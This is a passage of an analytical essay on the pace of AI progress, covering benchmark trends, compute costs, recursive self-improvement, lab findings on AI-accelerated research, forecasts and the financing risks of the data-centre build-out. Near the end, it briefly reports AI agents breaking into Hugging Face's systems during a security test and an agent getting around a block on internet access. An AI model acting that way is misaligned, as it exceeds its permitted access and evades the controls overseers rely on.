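| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
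| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | – |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and every three or four months after that. Neither column shows a slowdown.

However, the last horizon is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and it was running out of the second kind. In January METR (2026) increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but a progress report from METR (2026) soon described the larger set as "now nearly saturated".

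The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

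Multiplying an AI's time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, and a steady doubling time understates recent progress relative to earlier progress.

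METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Companies can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but choosing a research direction isn't such a problem. Most of the tests behind the ECI also have checkable answers, so the figures may overstate progress in work whose results can't be checked this way.

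### What each advance costs

Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. Companies have also hired quickly. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to roughly 3,000 by August 2025, though many of them weren't researchers.

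If compute grows fivefold each year while the ECI rises by a constant amount, AI progress is getting harder very fast, in the sense that each extra point takes about five times as much training compute as it did a year earlier. By comparison, chip makers had to double their research effort only about every ten years to keep up with Moore's law.

An index point is an arbitrary unit, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the horizon at 80% reliability. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, and a point gained in 2026 would represent many more hours of work than a point gained in 2023. Whether the extra hours are worth five times the compute depends on what customers will pay for them.

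Meanwhile, matching the performance of older models has become much cheaper. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. GPT-5.4 Nano, a very small model that OpenAI released in March 2026, scored 146 on the ECI, about the same as OpenAI's best model eleven months earlier. A company that stopped trying to lead could therefore keep cutting its prices for some time, even if it couldn't afford the next advance.

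### If growth in compute slows

Suppose that the ECI rises by 15 points a year and that all of this comes from compute growing fivefold. If each multiplication of compute adds the same number of points, the yearly gain is

15 × ln(growth factor) ÷ ln(5)

| Yearly growth in compute | Points a year |
| --- | --- |
| 5 times | 15 |
| 3 times | 10 |
| 2 times | 6.5 |
| 1.5 times | 4 |
| None | 0 |

Growth of 1.5 times a year would still be very fast for most industries, but it would cut progress by about three-quarters.

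This calculation attributes all the progress to compute. If better algorithms also act like extra compute, and multiply it by 2.8 a year as Ho's estimate implies, companies were increasing their effective compute 14-fold a year. If growth in actual compute then fell to 1.5 times a year and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, progress would slow to about 8 points a year.

They might not, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this dependence and conclude that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute:

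future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means the exponential rate, so slowing from 5 times a year to 1.5 times reduces it to a quarter, as in the first calculation. A horizon that had doubled every four months would then double every 16. Naam puts the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at about 4 hours for 80% reliability. Getting from there to a working month, about 167 hours, would take under two years at the old pace and about seven at the new one. The further away a milestone is, the more a slowdown delays it. Whitfill and his co-authors used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows by 2030, so the delay in their projections builds up gradually.

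Their formula assumes that progress stops if compute stops growing, so it can't show whether AI systems could make up for missing chips by inventing better algorithms. History is little help, because compute and staff grew while algorithms improved, all at fairly steady rates, and their separate effects are hard to tell apart. The range of 4 to 8 points therefore covers only two simple models. A third, in which AI takes over research, would give a higher figure.

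### Earlier claims that progress had hit a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger neural networks would remain unreliable unless researchers combined them with symbolic methods. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 13 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ECI. If by a wall Marcus meant that larger networks would stop improving, he was wrong, but language models still made up facts in 2026, so he was right that reliability would remain a problem.

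In November 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors, told Reuters that the gains from training larger models on more text had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 138, five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier.

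The reports were fairly accurate about that method but wrong about the field as a whole. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. o1 also used more compute to answer each question. Progress sped up because companies had a second technique ready when returns on the first were falling, which is also how the chip industry kept Moore's law going.

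GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 24 points above GPT-4. The step looked small because OpenAI had released several models in between, including o3-pro in June, which scored only 2.5 points below GPT-5. Many users were disappointed, and some commentators took GPT-5 as a sign that language models had nearly reached their limit. Ten months later, Claude Fable 5 scored more than 12 points above GPT-5.

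These failed predictions don't show that the next claim of a slowdown will be wrong. Anyone who expected the 2024 slowdown to end had to trust that someone would find a new method. But their failure is a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from a single release, which can disappoint because of its timing or its name.

### When AI research can feed itself

AI that does AI research could change the relationship between cost and progress. Suppose that AI systems supply the research effort *S* in the research productivity equation, g = αS^λ / A^β, and that this effort grows in step with the level of the technology, *A*. Growth is then proportional to

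A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If they are equal, growth stays constant, and if β is larger, growth slows even though the researchers keep improving.

Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If β is 1.5, they take about 17, 24 and 34 months. AI does all of the research in both cases, so full automation alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. Transistor counts would have easily met the condition for one, since β was only about a fifth of λ, but the chips didn't do the research that improved them.

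Estimates of λ/β for software are close to 1 and very uncertain. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found about 0.8 for chess programs and 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a middle value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in a study of how fast a software intelligence explosion might be. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether the loop would speed up.

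The condition is also stricter if effort grows more slowly than the technology. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers still have to share the chips for their experiments. If doubling *A* multiplies useful effort by only 2^θ, with θ below 1, growth speeds up only when θλ is larger than β. With λ/β at 1.2, a θ of 0.8 is too low. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. Labour could replace compute quite well in one version of their analysis and hardly at all in another.

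In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) generalise the condition to several loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the quantity before it. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, so one weak link can cancel the effect of several strong ones. In a rough calculation in September, they found that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger. They also allow that AI might get better at the tests AI researchers use without getting better at most economically valuable work.

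Another model from the same month, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), also includes the delay before an improvement speeds up research. A company has to train, test and deploy a new AI model before its researchers can use it. Even self-reinforcing progress can be slow if each cycle takes half a year.

### What the laboratories have measured

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company expected overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

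A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave success rates for its coding agents on real research work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October thus succeeded more often on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long, which suggests that the length of research task agents can complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

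OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate to agents. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, though some who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas in conversation with an agent.

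By October each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, 11 times as much as in May. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day. Yet *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI was 16.4 points a year from August 2025, slightly faster than Epoch's 14 points for the whole field. So far, progress has sped up only a little despite the large increase in agent use, but a new model takes months to train, so the effect may not have appeared yet.

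The strongest evidence of an acceleration comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and thought that AI assistance probably accounted for most of it. The blogger thezvi quotes these findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

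Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying that the details could help competitors speed up too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

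Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates of the effect ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies.

Public scores suggest why. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to August 2025 (from 130 to 144), and then by about 21 points a year until June 2026 (to 162). The best score from any company rose by about 15 points a year in the second period, close to its earlier pace. Anthropic started that period more than five points behind OpenAI, so some of its acceleration was catching up. Naam makes the same objection and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. However, public scores leave out Anthropic's unreleased models,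 which METR included.

Naam mainly argues that test scores overstate what agents can do in real research. He calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes in OpenAI's research and about 9 minutes in Google's. Extrapolations from test scores give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR times people who are new to the code, and a specialist who knows it can be up to ten times as fast, but this explains only part of the gap. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected.

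The gap is smaller at lower reliability. If agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour tasks, OpenAI's 50% horizon is probably around two or three hours, perhaps a fifth of METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher who can check an agent's work quickly may accept 50% reliability, while one who has to trust the result will want 80% or better. Both figures can be right, and they suggest that agents are good at producing research work but still need people to find its errors.

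AI was therefore probably speeding up AI research by late 2026, perhaps a great deal at Anthropic, but the field as a whole had not clearly sped up since 2024. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration within a year, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in its final view.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project's forecasters sharply changed their view after the METR report. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research completely, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously given a median date of about 2030. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Thezvi, who reports these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also takes the METR report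 seriously but thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, expected it in 2047. This is partly a different question from when AI will take over AI research, because the institute's definition requires an AI better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job, which is far more demanding. The survey also came before METR's report. But these differences can't explain a twenty-year gap between the forecasts unless AI takes a very long time to go from automating its own research to automating other office work.

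The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that companies could at first scale up reinforcement learning quickly because it used a tiny share of their compute. By July 2025, xAI was using about as much compute on it as on ordinary training for its Grok 4 model. From that point, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. The ECI kept rising at its usual rate for at least the next eleven months, which counts slightly against Ord, but he did not predict a slowdown before 2027.

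These forecasts differ mainly on whether AI's own research can replace growth in compute. Ord attributes the gains since 2024 largely to inputs that companies can't keep multiplying, and Whitfill's formula leads to the same conclusion. AI Futures expects better AI researchers to find better algorithms fast enough to compensate, which requires θλ to be larger than β. METR found an acceleration that training compute doesn't explain, which is evidence for that view. But it is weak evidence for moving a forecast by three years, because the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, covers one company, and relies on data that almost nobody else has seen.

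## Whether the money and political support for AI will last

AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, and by late 2026 that growth cost more than most of the richest technology companies could fund from their income. AI had far more paying customers than in any earlier boom, but it relied on borrowed money, which had played little part in its earlier collapses. Some people had also begun to slow its progress deliberately.

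### How 2026 compares with 1966, 1973 and 1987

| | 1966 | 1973 | 1987 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What lost support | US machine translation | AI in Britain | Expert systems | – |
| Main payers | Three agencies acting together | One research council | DARPA and company customers | Four technology giants, other investors, lenders and customers |
| Income from users | Hardly any | Hardly any | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | $33 billion in nine months at Anthropic alone |
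| Debt | None | None | Little | Heavy and growing |
| Upkeep | Editors for every translation | Expensive computers | Staff to rewrite the rules | Computing for every answer, and new chips about every six years |
| Dated promises | Working translation within five years (made in 1954) | Simon's 1960 forecasts of what machines would do by 1970 and 1985 | Military machines, and Japan's new computers by 1992 | Sales and costs in 2027 and 2028 |

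No single report could end most of AI's funding in 2026 the way the ALPAC report did for machine translation. AI's largest funders are now the hyperscalers, the few companies that build most of the big data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. If one of them lost interest, the other three could keep buying chips. But they sell computing to some of the same AI laboratories and borrow from the same lenders, so the same bad news could make all four cut back together.

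The promises have also changed, from Simon's predictions of what machines would be able to do to companies' forecasts of their own sales and costs. In October 2026 Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and Meta said it expected to make its AI model Muse more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. Investors will soon be able to check these forecasts and can sell their shares if the companies miss them.

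### What customers pay

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its accounts are the best evidence of what customers pay for AI. Revenue was $33.2 billion in the nine months to September, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. Growth was slowing, since these figures imply that revenue rose by over 140% between the first quarter and the second. Still, growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. The five largest customers paid about a quarter of the total and none paid more than 10%, so the company could survive losing any one of them.

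Upkeep helped to ruin the expert systems market because customers had to pay for it themselves. With language models, most of it is paid for by the developer, who has to supply computing power for every answer. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, more than half of its revenue. That share fell to roughly 30% in the third quarter, when it spent about $5 billion.

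Anthropic's future bills are much larger. It has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, which is about a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts its cash at about $230 billion after the share sale, so it can pay for a few years even if growth disappoints.

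Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion, but about $94 billion of this was an accounting effect. It arose because the company's financing agreements, mainly notes that investors can exchange for shares, became more valuable as the company did. By its own adjusted measure, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of the year, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

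OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares before 2027, and outsiders know less about its finances. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, but Axios didn't name its sources.

Cloud companies are earning more as well. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in the third quarter to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Some of this money originally came from the cloud companies themselves, which invest in laboratories that then buy computing from them. But Anthropic's accounts show that its purchases explain less than a fifth of the growth. The two cloud businesses together took in about $28 billion more than a year earlier, and Anthropic spent at most $5 billion with them. Anthropic's own customers paid it more than three times that amount. OpenAI has not published figures that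 would allow the same calculation.

Nvidia's results were also strong. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier, and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Mint. Analysts had expected about $109 billion and $125.5 billion, The National reports. Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from the hyperscalers' spending, so these results aren't separate evidence that AI pays.

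### Spending more than they earn

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and chips, in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole. The top of that range was $745 billion in July, but it fell because suppliers were late delivering capacity to Microsoft, not because Microsoft wanted less.

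None of the four had announced a spending cut for 2027. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the total is likely to reach $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates it could be as high as $1.16 trillion, which would leave the hyperscalers about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

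Three of the four companies already had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. Free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. These figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. Over the previous 12 months, the four together still had $62 billion left, 70% less than a year earlier.

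The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value within a day of reporting their results. Alphabet's shares fell the most, by 13%, partly because its search advertising was growing more slowly as people read AI summaries and clicked on fewer links. AI is a growing business for Google, but it also threatens the search advertising that helps pay for it.

The consultancy Gartner estimates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return (reported in Ma, 2026, *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*). That is $1.7 trillion a year over five years. In the third quarter, Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses together were taking in revenue at a rate of about $307 billion a year, and much of that was unrelated to AI. To earn that return, the owners need sales to keep growing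 very quickly for several years.

### Borrowed money

Companies that spend more than they earn have to sell shares or borrow. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. In the opinion column *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, Minevich (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure.

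The risk depends on who is borrowing. Microsoft could stop building data centres tomorrow and repay its debts from selling office software. CoreWeave, which rents out computers with Nvidia chips, has no other large business. In October the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, meaning a buyer would earn that much a year if the company repaid in full. Investors ask for that much only when they seriously doubt they will be repaid. Minevich also cites a Reuters figure that puts CoreWeave's chance of default within five years at nearly 63%. If the figure comes from market prices, as such estimates usually do, it probably overstates the danger, because those prices also reflect the extra return investors want for taking the risk.

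CoreWeave's chief executive told his staff that the company's contracts were more than enough to cover its debts. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist Ma quotes, considers CoreWeave one of the riskiest bets in the build-out, so its troubles may not extend to the rest.

Borrowing costs also depend on events outside AI. By October the war with Iran and the price of oil had driven bond yields to their highest level in more than 20 years, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. Expensive borrowing could reduce funding for AI regardless of how well the research is going, just as cheap oil reduced funding for American fusion research.

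Some customers can keep buying only because suppliers help to pay. According to Minevich, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data-centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI, and has agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Meta planned to raise $95 billion from investors with the support of the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Such deals can be sensible, since a supplier may understand its customer's prospects better than a bank. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses future sales and has to honour its guarantee at the same time.

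### What investors thought in November

In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, a record net 38% said that companies were overinvesting, meaning that they outnumbered those who said companies were underinvesting by 38 percentage points. The net share holding more technology stock than their benchmark fell from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly fall since June 2006. CNA reports that 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

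The survey measured the opinions of 169 investors with $461 billion between them. More of them were still overweight in technology stocks than underweight, and only about 3% expected a recession. Greenhaus points out that since 2023 people had taken one event after another as a sign of the end, and that the market had gone on to new highs each time. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were more hopeful about 2027, according to Mint. Both banks were lead underwriters of Anthropic's share sale, and each earned more than $110 million from it.

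Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November may account for some of the fall in the company's shares. He left after Nvidia learned of personal conduct that broke its code, so his departure isn't evidence about demand for AI. It also can't explain much of the survey's results, because the fund managers answered between 6 and 12 November. Nvidia lost about $410 billion in market value in the days after he left. But Minevich, citing CNBC, puts its total loss since a record high on 6 October at nearly $2 trillion, so about four-fifths of the fall came before the resignation. Chip makers' shares as a group had fallen 27% since early October.

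In the middle of this, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. About half of the institutions that applied got no shares. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, up 17%. Headlines that valued the company at $2 trillion used the higher opening price. A private sale led by its suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, raised a further $26 billion, about a quarter of the total.

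Fund managers who were selling technology stocks were evidently still willing to buy shares in an AI laboratory with fast-growing revenue. Lenders and investors were less willing to back companies that build data centres. The Australian builder Firmus pulled back from a planned listing in October (Mathis, 2026, *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*).

Venture capitalists invested $98.4 billion in young companies in the United States in the third quarter, according to NVCA, the American venture capital association, and the data company PitchBook. That was low only compared with the previous two quarters. The total for the first nine months was $515.8 billion, already 44% above the record for a full year, and AI companies received 82.7% of it.

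Global venture funding for AI fell to $103.3 billion in the third quarter, after $392 billion in the first half of the year, according to CB Insights data in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). The fall came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had raised about $217 billion of the first-half total. Funding for other AI companies rose from about $88 billion a quarter in the first half to $93 billion in the third quarter. It was going to fewer of them, since the number of AI deals over the nine months was 21% lower than a year earlier.

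### The telecoms crash of 2000–2002

Investors in a technology can lose heavily while more and more people use it. After a 1996 law opened American telephone markets to competition, companies spent more than $500 billion in five years on fibre-optic cables and other equipment, and borrowed most of the money. Many relied on a claim by the telephone company WorldCom that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth of about 2,000-fold in three years. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that traffic was doubling about once a year, or growing about eightfold in three years.

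Demand therefore grew fast but still fell far short of the capacity companies had built. Most estimates at the time were that less than 5% of installed fibre was in use. Global Crossing, which had laid cables across the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July after admitting to accounting fraud. Telecoms shares lost about $2 trillion in value, and around half a million people lost their jobs. Suppliers that had lent to their customers also suffered. The equipment maker Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, the wireless company Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001.

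The share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about 70% in 2006. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, a tiny fraction of what its network had cost. Cheap network capacity like this helped make services such as YouTube possible.

AI companies in 2026 also depended on debt, loans from suppliers and very high forecasts of demand. But the cables of 2001 were mostly idle, whereas Google said in October 2026 that it had more demand for its data centres than it could meet. The hyperscalers also had large profits from other businesses, which Global Crossing never had. These differences make a collapse of the whole industry less likely than in 2001, but shareholders could still lose money if their company builds for a fivefold rise in demand and demand only doubles.

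### How a crash could slow research

Fibre lasts for decades, but Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years. A crash would still leave a lot of computing power behind. Suppose companies had been doubling the amount they install each year and then stopped buying. Because most of the chips would be nearly new, only 11% of the capacity would have reached the end of its six-year life after three years, and about half after five.

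People could therefore keep using language models, probably at lower prices because bankrupt owners would be selling their equipment. Surviving laboratories could buy some of that equipment cheaply and keep training larger models for a while. Anthropic's cash would cover more than three years of payments at the rate due over the next 12 months.

Research on more capable models would suffer more than use of existing ones, because it has relied on computing power growing several-fold each year. In simple models of AI development, if this growth fell to 1.5 times a year, progress would slow by about half to three-quarters, though AI systems that invent better algorithms might offset some of the slowdown.

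A company under pressure is also likely to cut research that would take a long time to earn money. Lucent owned Bell Labs, where physicists had invented the transistor. Lucent shrank and merged with the French company Alcatel, and in 2008 the combined company pulled Bell Labs out of basic physics research. AI laboratories short of money would probably protect products that already sell. Cutting research would do the most harm if the next advance had to come from a new method, as it did in 2024, when returns from training larger models on more text fell.

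### Slowing down on purpose

In 2026 AI companies also stopped some of their own work because they weren't sure they could control it. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

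These pauses seem to have been short, since by November OpenAI was describing how its researchers had developed a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Unlike in the stalls and funding cuts of the past, the companies kept their money and staff, and they paused because the systems could do more than expected.

Rivals would have to agree to a longer slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in a September essay, arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used the time to work on alignment (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe,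 whatever the business or political pressure.

The promise will be expensive to keep. Anthropic owes about $70 billion for computing and infrastructure in the next year, presumably whether or not it releases a new model, and its shareholders paid a price that assumes fast growth. Its cash gives it more freedom than most companies would have. But The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports that about 80 researchers, executives and academics called the company reckless the day before its shares began trading. Others accuse it of breaking earlier promises on safety.

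The American government was not asking for a slowdown. President Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI, and that month he signed a voluntary agreement with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. A Democratic-led Congress may be stricter from 2027. AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50* lists a crackdown by that Congress among investors' worries, along with growing public hostility to AI. But Trump can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A strict federal law therefore seems unlikely before 2029 unless an accident or something else changes his mind. Congress could still hold hearings and attach conditions to spending.

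Local opponents can stop a data centre without a national majority, because a town council can refuse permission. People object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use. In October residents of Kenilworth, New Jersey, protested against a CoreWeave data centre. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Much of that total was delayed rather than blocked, and a company that loses one site can look for another. But a builder like CoreWeave has to pay interest while it waits, so a year's delay could harm it more than it would harm Microsoft.
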